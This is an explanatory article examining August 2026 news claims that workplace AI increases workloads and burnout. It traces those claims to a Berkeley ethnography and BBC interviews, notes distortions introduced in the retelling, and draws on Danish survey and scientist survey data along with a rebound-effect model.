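# Does AI increase workloads and burnout? The August 2026 reports and the evidence behind them

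## What was reported in August 2026

In August 2026 news outlets in several countries, including Sweden, Israel, China, Ukraine and the United States, reported that people who work with AI take on more tasks, work faster, lose their breaks and face a growing risk of burnout. Employers buy generative AI, which produces text, code or images in response to written requests, and AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little human input, largely to save labour. The reports contradicted technology executives, who have predicted for years that some of the saving would reach employees as free time, perhaps as a four-day week.

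Most of the coverage is based on an eight-month study by two researchers at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, and on BBC interviews with people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The study looked at ordinary employees using AI tools in their jobs at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The BBC's interviewees talked mostly about the race to build AI, which would probably mean long hours even without the tools. Several outlets presented the two as a single finding.

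### Workload, intensity, recovery and burnout

Workload, the amount of work a person has to do in a given period, can change without a change in working hours, and vice versa. In *AI skulle spara tid*, a report for the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Jacobs (2026) quotes the Norwegian developer Anine Aarvold Harto as telling a Norwegian newspaper that when a two-day task shrinks to two hours, the rest of the time does not become free and she just has to produce more. Two eight-hour days have room for eight two-hour tasks, so if all her work sped up this much and new tasks kept coming, Harto could finish eight times as much without working overtime.

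Work intensification means more effort or more tasks packed into each working hour, whether or not the hours increase. Harto's example would qualify, at least by number of tasks, though that number doesn't measure how tiring the day is. Xingqi Maggie Ye, the doctoral student who did the fieldwork for the Berkeley study, said in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that the workday becomes "denser and more cognitively demanding" as people broaden their jobs and keep several AI-assisted tasks going at once.

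Recovery is the return of energy and attention during breaks, evenings and days off. A person can lose recovery without working much longer. For example, someone who sends a few prompts to an AI tool over lunch may add only five minutes to the workday but still lose the break. Ye told Counts that over time, reduced recovery together with constant task switching can impair judgment and lead to more errors.

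The World Health Organization's official definition of burnout is narrower than everyday use of the word. Its *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed". The three dimensions are exhaustion, greater mental distance from one's job (or cynicism about it), and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO applies the term only to work and does not class burnout as a medical condition. Its International Classification of Diseases lists burnout in a chapter on reasons why people contact health services. Medical Xpress' *'Burn-out' is an 'occupational phenomenon' not disease* (2019) reports that the WHO issued a correction a day after mistakenly announcing that burnout was entering the classification for the first time, when an earlier edition had already included it.

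Under this definition, burnout comes from lasting stress, and exhaustion is only one of its three dimensions, so a tiring week with AI tools is not burnout.

### The reports

Jacobs's article appeared on 1 August under a headline that translates roughly as "AI was supposed to save time – instead it creates 'factories of burnt-out people'". Summarizing the Berkeley study, Jacobs wrote that AI in many cases leads to a faster pace rather than shorter days, and that employees take on more tasks when the tasks become easier. Designers start to program, and researchers take on technical work that used to be outside their field. Because the tools are always at hand, people use them in meetings and during breaks that once gave them some rest, and they keep several processes running at once. Jacobs also included Harto's remark and the story of Ky Decker, a US software developer who quit over rising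 productivity demands. The article also reported warnings from researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics that companies underestimate the risk of stress.

On 10 August, the Israeli news site Srugim published *'הרבה יותר עבודה מבעבר'* ("Much more work than before") (לוי, 2026). The headline refers to a study that casts doubt on AI's great promise. According to the summary below it, workers must take on more tasks and work faster, sometimes for up to 90 hours a week, while layoffs in the technology industry widen and retraining lags behind.

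A day later, *AI skulle ge mer fritid* (Andersen, 2026), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, also combined the BBC interviews with the Berkeley study, at greater length. Most of the article retells the interviews. A section on the study follows, with the heading that AI makes people work faster and longer.

### Where the claims came from

The Berkeley findings that Jacobs presented as new research were almost six months old. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) had published them on 9 February in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, an article in the magazine Harvard Business Review. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* puts the fieldwork between April and December 2025, so the employees in the study were using the AI tools of 2025. Counts also notes that the research was still in progress when the article came out, which Jacobs and Andersen both omit.

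The study had already been in the news in February, and it resurfaced in Sweden through Norwegian coverage. Jacobs links to the Harvard Business Review article but attributes the central conclusion, that employees take on more tasks instead of working less, to the Norwegian news site Nettavisen, so Swedish readers got it third-hand.

The 90-hour week comes from a different and much more recent source, a BBC report. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), dates that report to 10 August, the same day as the Srugim piece. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) and Dellinger's *If AI Helps People Work Less* (2026), written for the US technology site Gizmodo, followed on 11 August. InternetUA published the story for Ukrainian readers on 13 August, in *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин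 на тиждень* (2026). It took the story from another Ukrainian site, NV, which had it from Gizmodo, which had it from the BBC.

The twelve outlets that made the same claim relied on one study and one set of interviews, plus comments that reporters added from a few individuals, so their reports are not twelve separate confirmations. On 4 November, Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) used the Berkeley study again, alongside an analysis of computer records from 9,140 office workers. According to its headline, AI users were "working" up to 90 minutes longer a day, but the analysis measured workday spans, the time between the first and last recorded activity, including breaks.

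### What changed in the retelling

Some of the errors are harmless but help trace who copied whom. Dellinger links to the Berkeley study in Harvard Business Review but credits it to Harvard Business School, although the researchers work at Berkeley. InternetUA made the same mistake two days later. Both articles also cite an "AI Work Institute" for figures on time saved and lost, though the web address in Dellinger's link belongs to the Work AI Institute of the software company Glean.

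Other changes altered the facts. According to TechSpot, a former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks there, then moved to another AI start-up, where the usual week is closer to 50 to 60 hours. The Chinese report gives the same account. Dellinger mistakenly gives 50 to 60 hours as the standard at OpenAI, making the story milder than the original, and InternetUA repeats the error.

The 90-hour figure also varied between reports. TechSpot reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described major development pushes, called sprints, that can last for weeks and take *more than* 90 hours a week. Srugim and InternetUA report weeks of *up to* 90 hours. Andersen gives both versions in one article, but reports in the headline that technology workers now work 90 hours a week, without mentioning sprints. Readers could take 90 hours to be a rare maximum or a normal week, but the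 interviews support neither reading and don't show how many employees work such weeks.

Reports similarly overstated the size of the Berkeley study. The company had about 200 employees, and Ye told Counts that she observed work there and interviewed more than 40 people. Jacobs gave the size of the company as the size of the sample, writing that the researchers followed about 200 employees. Andersen went further and wrote that they followed hundreds.

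The summary by לוי also changes who wanted the extra work. In the summary, workers *must* take on more tasks, which fits what the BBC's interviewees said about their employers. But in the Berkeley study, Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees did more "often without being asked to do so". The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since a manager who stops issuing demands would not stop people from taking on extra work on their own.

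Andersen's claim that workdays grew longer is harder to judge. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day", which could mean more hours in total or roughly the same amount of work spread from morning to late evening. The one-line summary that Harvard Business Review published with the article includes the phrase "unsustainable hours", so Andersen had some ground for concluding that total hours rose.

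Jacobs's article quotes the researchers as warning that companies risk becoming "factories for burnout" if they introduce AI without adjusting workloads. His headline quotes this as "factories of burnt-out people". The two wordings suggest a loose translation rather than the researchers' own words. The phrase does not appear in Counts's interview with Ye, or in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a February report on the researchers' warnings in the business magazine Fortune. The closest match is in a February article about the study on the technology site TechCrunch, where a journalist described companies at risk of becoming burnout machines. Most likely, "machines" became "factories" in translation between English, Norwegian and Swedish, and the journalist's phrase was misattributed to the researchers. This is an inference from the wording, and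 Nettavisen may have had another source.

### A risk of burnout is not a rate

In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the researchers' warning that nonstop work could later lead to problems including burnout and mental fatigue. Other writers soon presented this warning as a finding. In March, Fortune (2026) itself wrote that the heavier workload at the company "subsequently led to more burnout". The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that research had found that AI adoption accelerates burnout. The headline of ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* describes teams facing "higher levels of burnout". Jacobs's headline was dramatic, but he was more careful about burnout, which he described as a growing risk.

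The phrase "higher levels" implies that someone measured burnout. A burnout rate is the share of people in a defined group who meet a fixed criterion. To measure it, researchers have to ask everyone in the group, or a representative sample, the same questions about exhaustion, distance from the job and effectiveness, and decide which scores count as burnout. To show that AI raised the rate, they also need a comparison rate, either from the same people before they had AI tools or from similar people without them.

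Ye instead watched people work, sat in on meetings and interviewed employees about what had changed and how they felt at the end of the day. Some told her that they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect, though the word "burnout" does not come up in her interview with Counts. Her method is a good way to find out how strain builds up, including things no one would have thought to put in a questionnaire, but it cannot show what percentage of workers are affected, and Ye does not offer a figure.

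The "burnout risk" in news reports based on this study therefore refers to conditions that the researchers saw and expect to wear people down if they last. They may well be right, but the study doesn't show how many people at the company were burnt out, or whether there were more of them than before.

The label "AI burnout", which also spread in August, has an even looser meaning. In *AI-burnout*, also for Dagens PS, the career coach Jansdotter (2026) used it for mental tiredness that comes from using AI tools too much at work, or in the wrong way. That definition doesn't require chronic stress, cynicism or reduced effectiveness, so tiredness after a single long afternoon could count. A week later, InternetUA's *ШІ не звільняє від роботи* (2026) presented the views of Nick Sanchez, a Californian psychotherapist who says that about 99% of his clients name burnout as one of their main problems.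 This is the only percentage in the August coverage that resembles a burnout rate, but it describes people who had already decided to see a therapist, mainly entrepreneurs, executives and high performers in the technology industry. It could be just as high if AI had no effect on them.

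## The Berkeley study of one technology company

Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor of management at Berkeley's Haas School of Business, have not named the company they studied. It offered employees subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them, and according to Tech Brew (2026), it let workers figure out the rest. The extra work that Ye saw therefore didn't come from an order to use AI, though employees may have felt that their colleagues or managers expected them to use it.

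### Watching people work

The study uses ethnography, a method that anthropologists developed for studying communities. The researcher spends months among a group, watches what people do, talks with them, takes notes and looks for patterns. Management researchers use it in offices partly because people describe their own jobs inaccurately. People leave out habits they no longer notice, and they tend to describe what they planned to do that day instead of what they did.

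Isarta reports that the observation took place two days a week, which would come to about 70 days over eight months. Ye told Counts that she watched how people structured their days and moved between tasks, and which tools they used for which kinds of work. In meetings she listened to how employees talked about AI, including when they disagreed. Moth, in *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*, adds that the researchers tracked internal communications, which Ye does not mention in her interview.

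The interviews covered engineering, product, design, research and operations. They were semi-structured, meaning Ye had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever people raised. She asked people to describe their workflows, how they divided their time, and what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before. Observation and interviews can correct each other. For example, a designer may sincerely report that AI saves an hour a day, and an observer can see how the designer uses that hour.

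Ye told Counts that she and Ranganathan started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. Ethnographers do this deliberately, to learn which questions are worth asking. A researcher who had set out to measure the minutes saved per task would probably have missed the prompts that people sent while eating. In an experiment, starting this way would be a serious flaw, because researchers who decide afterwards what to look for can nearly always find something.

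Ye says she realized there was something interesting to theorize when the pattern she saw did not fit the dominant story about AI. That is a sensible way to choose a subject, but it favours surprising patterns over ordinary ones, such as employees using AI to finish a report early and then going home. The observations that suggested a theory also cannot serve as an independent test of it.

*Aruna Ranganathan*, a VoxDev profile from her time at Stanford, describes research that combines field experiments and quantitative designs with ethnography and interviews, mostly on people in low-income occupations in developing countries. She and Ye have so far used only ethnography and interviews in their published work on AI.

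### Designers who write code

Ye told Counts that work intensified in three main ways. One was task expansion, in which people took on work that others used to do or that nobody did. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. According to Isarta, people often began by just trying something out, then kept the new task. Landymore points out in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that the company would once have used outside contractors or hired someone for some of this work.

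Employees no longer had to wait for a specialist, and ITPro reports that they found the wider role empowering. The company saved money on outside help.

Engineers had to make sure that the code designers wrote with AI worked with the rest of the company's software. Some of their colleagues were "vibe coding", which means describing to an AI tool what a program should do and accepting its code with little or no reading. Ranganathan and Ye wrote that engineers reviewed and corrected this code, coached the people who produced it and finished colleagues' half-done pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). Much of this work took place outside formal code review, so a manager who looked only at the review schedule would have underestimated it.

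Such a transfer can increase or reduce total work, depending on how long each person spends on it. Suppose an engineer would have needed two hours to build a small feature. A designer builds it with AI in three hours instead, and the engineer spends one hour fixing it. The engineer saves an hour, but the company spends four hours on a two-hour job. If the designer needs only one hour and the engineer ten minutes, the company saves 50 minutes. If nobody would have built the feature without AI, all the time spent on it is new work. Ranganathan and Ye report that engineers spent more time on review. They do not report how much more, or how much coding the engineers no longer had to do, so their findings cannot show which of these cases was typical.

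Still, a survey on time savings could easily have missed the problem. If surveyed, the designers would truthfully report that AI helped, because the extra work fell on someone else.

### Prompts at lunch and agents in the background

Employees also worked during moments that used to be pauses. Ye told Counts that people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to mind. Others sent them during meetings or while waiting for a file to load. Isarta describes employees who sent one last request before leaving their desks so that the AI could keep working while they were away.

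Ranganathan and Ye attribute this to how little effort it takes to start a task with AI. Starting a document at lunch without it would mean opening the file, remembering where things stood and facing a blank page, which would put most people off. Typing a sentence to an AI tool takes seconds and feels more like chatting, so employees rarely thought of it as extra work. Some noticed only after it had become a habit that their breaks no longer refreshed them as they used to.

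Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker who was not involved in the study, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who fill their breaks with tasks also give up relationships with colleagues. She considers those relationships as important to working life as the work itself. Ranganathan and Ye seem to share her concern, since the "AI practice" they recommend to companies includes protected time for people to talk to each other.

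Employees also began keeping more tasks going at once. They wrote code by hand while an AI tool generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, and revived tasks they had long put off because AI could supposedly handle them in the background. Ye also saw people leave AI processes running while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings. According to the researchers, employees did this partly because they felt they had a "partner" to help them through their workload.

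Supervising the AI took a lot of attention, because someone has to give each background task its instructions, check the result and decide what happens next. An employee running three agents that each need a decision every 15 minutes is interrupted every five minutes on average, even if all three do good work. Ranganathan and Ye describe workers constantly switching attention, frequently checking AI output and accumulating open tasks. ITPro quotes them as writing that many workers were "doing more at once – and feeling more pressure" than before they used AI.

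The software developer Willison (2026) recognized the pattern in his own work. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a blog post named after the article and published the same day, he wrote that he often has two or three projects running in parallel and gets a great deal done, but that after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He had also talked with people who were losing sleep because they could not resist building one more feature. His account makes the pattern more believable outside this one company, at least for programmers who use AI heavily. It is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because readers who had felt nothing similar had little reason to write about it.

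### How extra work becomes normal

Ranganathan and Ye argue that these changes reinforce one another. In the passage Landymore quotes, they write that AI speeds up certain tasks, which raises expectations for speed. Working faster makes people rely more on AI, and that reliance leads them to attempt a wider range of tasks, which increases the quantity and density of their work. Ye summarized the cycle for Counts, saying that greater capability leads to more output, which raises expectations and puts people under pressure to expand their work again.

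An invented example shows how the steps could fit together. A product manager used to ask the engineers for small changes to the company's website and now makes them herself with an AI tool. In the first month she makes five and enjoys it. By the third month, colleagues bring their requests straight to her, and her manager counts on the five changes when he plans the month. If she stopped, she would seem to be neglecting part of her job. When a sixth and seventh request arrive, she starts working on two changes at once, although nobody has told her to do more.

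The argument depends mostly on higher output leading to higher expectations. Without that step, people would take on extra tasks while the work was fun and drop them when they got tired. Ye told Counts that expectations can reset gradually because the expansion feels self-driven and even exciting at first, until what used to be extra effort counts as standard performance. Pressure comes from colleagues as well as managers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees felt it when they saw everyone around them doing more with AI. A voluntary task can therefore become close to compulsory within months, which helps explain how employees could take on work freely and still feel pressed.

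Tech Brew compared the findings with earlier technologies. More efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, and the power loom made textile workers labour harder because factories could now demand much more cloth. The comparison with the loom is loose, because factory owners set the production quotas, whereas employees at the company the Berkeley researchers studied began expanding their work themselves. Tech Brew's example of the self-checkout till is closer to what happened to the engineers, since cashiers now also have to supervise machines that let customers scan their own shopping.

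Ye told Counts only that a vicious cycle "can form", while Landymore wrote that the AI tools had created one. Single steps are much easier to observe than a whole cycle. Ye could watch a designer start to code and listen to an engineer talk about the extra reviewing. To show the whole cycle, she would have to follow the same people over time and see their expectations rise before their range of tasks widened. She would also have to rule out other causes of the higher expectations, such as a product launch. Eight months may well be long enough for this, but the published examples describe what people did without tracing how one person's job changed from month to month.

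The cycle also can't continue indefinitely, because even enthusiastic employees have limited hours. Ranganathan and Ye expect that if the pattern continues, the early surge in productivity will give way to poorer work and more resignations. They do not report a rise in errors or resignations at this company.

### Excitement in the moment, strain over time

Ye told Counts she was most surprised that people described the same work in two different ways. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more than before when they talked about prompting, trying things out and improving the results, but they sometimes talked about being busy and stretched when they considered their working lives as a whole. One employee told the researchers that people might expect to save time and work less, but "you just work the same amount or even more".

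Isarta reports that several participants similarly said they felt more productive but no less busy, and some felt busier. Both can be true because a person who finishes six tasks instead of three has been more productive, but also has more to worry about if eight more are waiting.

The contrast affects how researchers should measure the effects of AI. Employees surveyed right after an AI session would still be pleased with what they had just made, while those asked about the past three months would report more of the strain. Two surveys of the same staff could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be accurate. The contrast also suggests that employees may be slow to protect themselves, because each additional prompt feels good when they send it.

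In Ye's interpretation, strain builds up from many small bursts of work that each feel positive. That is plausible, but the interviews allow other explanations. People remember a whole season less accurately than an afternoon, and their general mood about work affects what they remember. The interviewees may also have been tired for reasons unrelated to AI, and a question about how their days had changed since AI arrived would encourage them to connect the two.

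Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* suggests that the employees' sense of greater productivity could be an illusion. It cites an anonymous employee of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who told a newsletter that generative AI had yet to prove productive there once people counted the proofreading, troubleshooting and "general babysitting". One employee at another firm is thin evidence, but the question is a good one. In Ranganathan and Ye's account, people are busy because AI lets them accomplish more, and they then take on too much. If Gizmodo's doubt is right, they are busy because the tools create extra work. An employer would limit the number of tasks in the first case and use AI for fewer tasks in the second. The two explanations could both be true at the same company, since the designers may have accomplished more while the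 engineers did the proofreading and troubleshooting. Researchers would need a count of finished, usable work to tell them apart, and Ranganathan and Ye have not published one.

### What one company can show

A study of this kind is good at finding mechanisms. One well-observed company is enough to show that extra work can appear without managers demanding it, though before February 2026 an executive could reasonably have assumed otherwise. The study also gives other researchers specific things to look for, such as hours of informal code review or prompts sent between noon and one.

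The study cannot show how common these things are. More than 40 interviews in a company of 200 is thorough coverage. If Ye spoke to a different person each time, she interviewed about a fifth of the staff. But the published findings mostly refer to "some" or "many" workers, and the article could read much the same whether 30 employees worked through lunch or 130 did. The people who had changed their habits most would also have had the most to tell her. If they were more willing to talk, or more memorable, the findings describe them better than they describe colleagues who used AI only a little.

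It is less certain that the findings apply outside this company. Gizmodo notes that the jobs in the article involve engineering, writing code and communicating on Slack, and doubts that a hospital receptionist or a school administrator would welcome the same changes. The effects may also differ because task expansion requires people who can choose their tasks. A product manager at a software firm can decide to build something, but patients set a hospital receptionist's pace, so an AI tool that shortened the paperwork might simply shorten the queue.

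Gizmodo supports its doubts with a 2024 Pew survey of US workers, in which 64% were highly satisfied with their relationships with co-workers but only 37% with their opportunities to develop skills. The article concludes that having fewer colleagues and more to learn would not make most people happier at work. The survey supports the point about colleagues better than the point about learning. People who are dissatisfied with their chances to learn may want more of them, and some of the designers who took up coding clearly enjoyed it.

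#### No comparison group

A claim that AI increased workloads needs a comparison, as does a claim about burnout. Ye studied a company where employees had broad access to AI tools and asked them what had changed after AI came in, so the evidence about work before AI rests largely on their memories. ITPro's statement that people worked longer hours once the company introduced AI sounds like the result of a before-and-after measurement, but Ranganathan and Ye have not published one.

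Things other than AI can increase workloads at a technology company over a year, such as winning a large customer, losing an experienced engineer or stopping hiring to save money. A hiring freeze matters most here, because the researchers found employees doing work that might once have justified a new hire. They see AI as the reason nobody needed to hire. But if the company had already decided not to hire, its staff would have had more to do anyway, and they would have used AI to cope. An observer in the office might not be able to tell which explanation was right.

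A company could test whether AI increases workloads by giving the tools to a random half of its teams, and to the other half six months later. If workloads grew equally in both halves during those six months, AI would not be the cause. The result could still be misleading, because engineers on the teams without AI might end up reviewing code from the teams that had it.

The analysis of computer records that Tech Times UK reported covers 467 companies and compares AI users with non-users. That comparison is not enough to show AI's effect, because the two groups may have differed from the start. People who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI. The records contain exact times for thousands of people but don't show what they were doing. Ye can explain this in detail for the people in the Berkeley study, but has published no times.

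#### No measure of hours or burnout

The published findings include no burnout rate and no figures for hours worked before or after AI. Other people have published their own burnout figures. The web page *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) lists as key findings that 83% of the employees said AI had increased their workload, and that 62% of mid-level staff, 61% of entry-level staff and 38% of managers reported burnout.

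All four numbers match a different study, a survey of 1,500 white-collar workers in North America, Europe and Asia by the talent advisory firm DHR Global. In IndustryWeek's *DHR Global*, 83% is the share of workers who report at least some burnout, from any cause. The other three are the shares of associates, entry-level employees and top executives who say that burnout makes them less engaged in their work. DHR Global's *The Burnout Problem Leaders Can’t Ignore* lists ordinary managers separately, at 48%. So the web page attached the numbers to the wrong study, changed what they measure and gave managers a figure that belongs to another group. Other burnout percentages attributed to "the Berkeley company" may come from a similar mix-up.

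#### Research in progress

No full paper or further results seem to have appeared since the February magazine article, and Tech Times UK was still citing the same ethnography in November. Ethnographers often take years to turn field notes into a journal article.

A full paper would normally explain how the researchers chose whom to interview, how they sorted their notes into the three patterns and how many people showed each one. It should also report whether any employees used AI a lot and had an easier day. Those cases would be especially useful because differences in their jobs or managers might show what keeps the cycle from starting.

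*The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same effects in questionnaires from 44 software practitioners in nine organizations. The practitioners reported saving time, but also spending effort on giving the tools context and on reviewing and correcting the output. The researchers could not determine whether the practitioners' mental workload had grown or shrunk overall.

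## How saved time turns into extra tasks

A tool that makes every task faster shortens the working week only if the number of tasks stays about the same. The software practitioners in Dasanayake's study, who saved time with AI but also had to check its output, could therefore have ended up with less work, more work or the same amount.

### The arithmetic of a working week

A simple formula gives a person's weekly hours:

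hours = number of tasks × (production time + checking time)

Production time is the time it takes to make something, by hand or with AI. Checking time is the time spent giving AI context and reviewing and correcting its output.

Suppose an analyst writes 20 short reports a week. Each takes her two hours, so she works 40 hours. With an AI tool she can produce a report in one hour, but she needs another 24 minutes to check it. The same 20 reports now take 28 hours, saving her 12 hours, or 30% of her week.

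Extra reports can use up the time saved. At 1.4 hours per report, she can write between 28 and 29 reports in 40 hours, about 43% more than before. If she writes 32, she works 44.8 hours, which is longer than before she had the tool, even though each report takes 30% less time.

She could easily end up there by mistake. AI has halved the production time, so she or her manager may assume that she can write twice as many reports. But 40 reports would take 56 hours, because checking them adds 16 unplanned hours.

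The formula doesn't account for report quality or fatigue. The analyst might use the saved time to write better reports, in which case production time would not fall by half. An hour of checking may also tire her more than an hour of writing.

### The rebound effect

The 32 reports in the example are an arbitrary number. To predict hours, one has to know how strongly the number of tasks responds when each task gets faster. Economists describe such responses with an elasticity, here called *e*. For small changes, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in time per task leads to about 0.5% more tasks. If the elasticity is constant, then

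number of tasks = 20 × (new time per task ÷ old time per task)^(−e)

Multiplying the number of tasks by the new time per task gives the hours worked, which are proportional to time per task raised to the power (1 − e). The analyst's time per report fell from 2 hours to 1.4, a ratio of 0.7, so she works 40 × 0.7^(1 − e) hours.

| Elasticity (e) | Reports per week | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 28 |
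| 0.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 34.1 | 47.8 |

If e is below 1, a faster tool shortens the analyst's week, though extra tasks take up some of the time saved. If e is exactly 1, her hours stay the same however fast the tool gets. If e is above 1, every increase in the tool's speed makes her week longer.

Energy economists call this the rebound effect. People use more of what has become cheaper, which cancels part of the expected saving. At an elasticity of 0.5, the analyst keeps about 6.5 of her 12 saved hours and loses the other 5.5 to the rebound. At 1.5, she loses all 12 and works almost eight hours more than before.

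The standard example is coal, which Tech Brew also mentioned. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain burned more coal because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places. *More Work for Mother* (1983), by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, describes a case closer to office work. Washing machines and other appliances made housework less strenuous but gave American housewives little free time. Standards of cleanliness rose, and housewives took over work that servants, commercial laundries and other family members used to do.

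The elasticity probably differs a lot between jobs. It should be close to zero for a hospital receptionist, whose workload depends on how many patients arrive. It could be well above 1 for a programmer whose company wants to build 300 features, at least until the features are finished or the programmer is exhausted.

### Volunteering, assignment and unreplaced colleagues

An elasticity measures how many tasks people add, but not why they add them. Workers may volunteer, as the designers who started coding did at the company the Berkeley researchers studied. Or managers may assign more work because they know the tools are faster.

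A third possibility is that colleagues leave and the company does not replace them. The remaining staff can then become overworked even if the total number of tasks stays the same. Suppose five analysts each write 20 reports a week, 100 in all. With AI, these reports take 140 hours, including 40 hours of checking, so four people could write them in 35 hours each. If the company keeps only three, each writes about 33 reports and works almost 47 hours. A manager who forgot about the checking would expect the reports to take 100 hours and might think three people were enough.

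One cause can also lead to another. In February, Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) warned that employers might start to expect the higher output regularly. Once employers do, a survey would record only managers' demands as the cause of the extra work, even if workers first took it on voluntarily.

### What Danish workers did with the time

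The most careful evidence on where saved time goes comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of hours and pay. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, marketing, law and teaching. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

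About three-quarters of the chatbot users reported saving time. Across all users, they saved an average of about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. This is a rough estimate, because respondents chose between ranges such as 15 to 60 minutes a day, and the economists converted each range into a single number. Marketing professionals saved the most, at about 6%, and teachers the least, at 0.7%.

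Of the users who saved time, 85% said they moved it to other tasks, and 29% spent more time on the tasks that had become faster. Only 7% used it for breaks and 6% for leisure. People could give several answers, and the percentages count people rather than minutes, so they do not mean that 85% of the saved time went into other tasks. Still, if chatbots had commonly let people go home early, more than 6% would probably have reported using the time for leisure.

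Spending saved time on another task does not always increase a person's workload. A teacher who writes letters to parents faster may use that time to plan lessons she would otherwise have planned at home on Sunday, so she has the same tasks but more free time.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore asked separately whether chatbots had created new workloads. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, 12% of users said yes. About 5% of users did more of the same tasks, and 8% had entirely new ones. Where employers did promote chatbots, the share with new tasks was roughly 18%. Some of this work exists only because of AI. For example, legal professionals wrote company policies on how to use it.

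AI also created work for some teachers who had never used a chatbot. Of these teachers, 10% reported new workloads, mostly from watching for and responding to their students' use of AI. The rebound effect cannot explain this, because chatbots had not saved these teachers any time.

The 12% at workplaces where employers had done nothing to promote the tools is consistent with workers volunteering for extra tasks, but does not prove it. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that new workloads can also arise when a team divides its tasks differently, or from the tools themselves. The higher share at workplaces that promoted chatbots is consistent with managers assigning the tasks. New tasks were especially common where employers offered training, and the economists suggest that the training may have been meant to help workers with new responsibilities. But employers may also offer training because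 their staff have already started doing new tasks.

#### Hours and pay

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots changed working hours by comparing users with non-users in the same occupations. They measured how each group's recorded hours had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Comparing changes rather than levels matters because users earned 4% to 9% more than non-users, and that whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out.

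By December 2024, chatbot use had not measurably changed hours or earnings. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, which for hours means 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

This result cannot show whether a rebound lengthens the week, because a saving of 3% is too small to test the idea. At an elasticity of 1.5, the rebound would add only about 37 minutes to a 40-hour week, which the study cannot rule out. If workers had kept all the saved time as free time, their hours would have fallen by 3%, which the study can rule out. Taken at face value, the results are compatible with any elasticity between about 0.3 and 1.7.

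Even this range assumes that recorded hours match the hours people work. Nearly all the respondents were full-time employees, and someone on a fixed salary may well have the same recorded hours whether they run out of work at three o'clock or keep working with AI until nine. Recorded hours did not change even for users who reported saving a lot of time each day, which is easier to explain if the records mostly reflect contracted hours.

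The records are better evidence about pay. Earnings did not grow faster for workers who reported new workloads than for comparable non-users. When asked directly, almost 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. So the Danish workers who took on extra tasks seem to have received no extra pay for them.

The study also found no sign that AI had left workers to cover for missing colleagues. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their total hours of employment relative to other workplaces, and people did not leave them at a higher rate. Employment of young workers had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. These results stop at December 2024, before AI agents were common at work. Employers might cut a team if an agent saves each worker a day a week, even if they would not have done so for a chatbot that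 saved an hour.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists have reported much larger time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

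Seven hours is almost six times the Danish average. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, since the scientists' survey is almost two years newer. The samples also differ. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the seven-hour average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, whereas the Danish figure includes users who saved nothing. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, whose economists helped lead the study, sells AI tools.

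An elasticity of 1 would mean that scientists put all the saved time back into research and work as many hours as before. They put back most of it, so the true figure may be slightly lower. The extra research seems to be largely voluntary, because scientists have more say than most employees in what they work on. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that most respondents described broader research agendas and greater ambition. Competition for grants and jobs could still make it risky to take the time off while rivals publish more.

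Codreanu and colleagues also asked scientists about their backlog of untested hypotheses, which had grown for 41% of respondents. About 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data.

A backlog can grow even while a laboratory gets more done. Suppose a group used to come up with four good ideas a month and had time to test all four. With AI, it comes up with ten and tests five. The group now runs 25% more experiments, but its backlog grows by five ideas a month.

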